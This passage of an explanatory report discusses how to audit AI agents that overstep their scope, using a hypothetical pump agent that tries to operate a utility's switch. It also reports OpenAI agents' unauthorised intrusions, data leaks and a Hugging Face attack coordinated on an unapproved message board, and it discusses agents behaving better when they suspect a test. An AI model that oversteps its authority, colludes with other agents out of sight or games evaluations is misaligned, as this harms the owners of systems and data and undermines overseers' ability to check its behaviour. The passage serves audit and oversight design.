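However, 50 runs are a small sample of the 882 that the judge cleared. Even with no breach found in those 50, up to 5.8% of all cleared runs, or about 51, could contain breaches at 95% confidence. If 72% of the judge's 331 findings were correct, it found about 238 real breaches, so it could have missed 51 of 289 and caught as few as 82%. Checking 300 cleared runs and finding no breach would have raised that minimum to about 96%.

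A utility could calibrate its own judge in the same way. Engineers from both companies would label a sample of evenings without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include plenty of evenings that the judge had cleared, so that the engineers can find what it missed. Caldwell and colleagues' judge cost an average of $0.23 per trajectory in the first comparison. At that price, judging one evening a day would cost about $84 a year, far less than the engineers' time would cost.

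The judge should score harm and authority separately. The pump agent's attempt at 18:40 would score zero for actual harm and very badly for authority. When Anthropic reviewed real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, a model rated how severe any harm was and, separately, how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. Users weren't assigned at random, so the checker may not explain the whole difference.

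### What a clean record proves

Suppose the pump agent goes through 128 simulated evenings and never tries to operate the switch. If its true rate of overstepping is r and the evenings are independent, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − r)^128

The chance of a clean result falls to 5% when r is about 2.3%. A clean result therefore rules out rates above 2.3% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 2%. With more runs, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

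If the switch looks attractive on 60 evenings a year, a rate of 2.3% would mean one or two attempts a year. To rule out more than one attempt in ten years, the utility would need about 1,800 clean runs. Collecting that many on real evenings would take thirty years, so most of the runs would have to be simulated.

The calculation is too optimistic when runs resemble each other. Yang, Zhou and colleagues covered their 128 tasks with only eight different scope statements. If an agent's behaviour depended entirely on which statement it received, a clean result would amount to eight independent observations and would be compatible with a rate of up to 31%. That is the extreme case, and the correct upper limit is probably much closer to 2.3%. Still, a utility would learn more from 128 varied evenings than from one hot evening repeated 128 times. It would also have to start counting again whenever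 the supplier replaced the agent's model.

A clean record also rules out less if the reviewer misses some breaches. If the reviewer notices a share s of all breaches, a clean record rules out only breach rates above about 2.3%/s. For a reviewer who notices half, that limit doubles to 4.6%.

The same problem arises if an agent recognises a test and behaves better in it. Suppose it suspects a test in 90% of simulated evenings and never oversteps in those. Only the other 10%, or about 13 of 128 runs, show how it would behave in use, so 128 clean runs would be compatible with it overstepping in up to about 23% of real evenings. Caldwell and colleagues can't tell whether such suspicion made ScopeBench's breach rates too low or too high.

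The utility can make its tests harder for the agent to recognise by replaying sensor readings and messages from real evenings, with only the test conditions changed. Anthropic took a similar precaution with its human testers, who knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. The best way to check the simulations is to compare them with records from actual operation. If the agent never tries the switch in simulations but tries it twice in its first summer, the simulations were not a reliable guide to its behaviour.

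### OpenAI's search through its own logs

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how hard it is to reconstruct what agents did when nobody has been checking their records all along. After disclosing the Hugging Face attack in July, the company began a wider review of its models' activity. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reports, citing two people briefed on the matter, that two months later the company still didn't know the full extent of that activity. On the day the report was published, OpenAI said that its agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

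By early October, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving unauthorised activity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). Kitson (2026) reports in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* that the review covers intrusions into Australian government platforms and costs more than $500,000 a day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that later that month OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them, according to the same article.

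These figures can't be used to calculate a rate of overstepping, because one organisation may have had several incidents and nobody has published how many runs the 50 petabytes contain. The number of known incidents will also tend to grow as the search continues, even if the agents now behave better.

But the review does show that keeping logs isn't enough. OpenAI evidently had a great deal of data, and critical incidents still went unnoticed or undisclosed for months. The pump agent produces far fewer records, and the utility can have them judged every night. It could also set an immediate alert for any attempt to operate a switch, since the policy forbids all such commands and even one attempt justifies a phone call.

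An auditor may need more than one agent's record to explain what happened. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated it over several days on a shared message board that nobody had approved. An auditor who read one agent's record might see only an agent following a suggestion. If the pump agent can exchange messages with the agents of other customers on the feeder, its record should include those messages. The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, since METR quotes such reasoning to explain how agents came to join the attack. But an auditor should rely on commands and meter readings to establish what an agent did.

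### Who should audit when two owners are affected

If the pump agent tries to close the tie switch, the water utility has the agent's trajectory, and the distributor has the switch's position, the work permits and the control room's messages, so neither can reconstruct what happened that evening alone. The utility also has a reason to interpret its agent's scope generously, because it may be liable for a breach, while the distributor has a reason to interpret it narrowly, particularly if its own control room failed to answer.

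For routine checks, the two companies could exchange short reports each morning. The utility would list the actions its agent attempted, and the distributor would list its switch and feeder readings. A program can compare the reports and flag any attempt to act on the distributor's equipment, or any change there that neither company can explain. This doesn't require the distributor to reveal its whole network or the utility to hand over everything the agent read.

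Someone independent of both companies should investigate a serious breach. Official investigators could examine all the companies involved in the 2003 blackout and the collision over Überlingen. A small town's utilities may not qualify for an official investigation, so they would have to name an outside auditor in their connection agreement and split the cost. Either company should be able to start an audit, because the one whose agent overstepped may not want one.

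METR's investigation is a useful model in some respects. METR took no payment from OpenAI, which removed one obvious conflict of interest. But the investigation focused mostly on a single week in July. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's own investigation and planned remedies. An auditor with a similar scope at the waterworks might explain the attempt at 18:40 without finding out whether the agent had tried the same thing in June. The agreement should therefore let the auditor follow the evidence into earlier evenings and both companies' systems, and set how long each company keeps its records.

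The auditor will sometimes have to decide what the scope meant. ScopeBench's five annotators disagreed about almost a third of the trajectories, even though they had written limits to apply and no money at stake. Two companies in a dispute would probably disagree more often. To reduce these disagreements, they can agree on the wording of the agent's scope before it starts work, including who owns each switch and whether a failed attempt counts as a breach.
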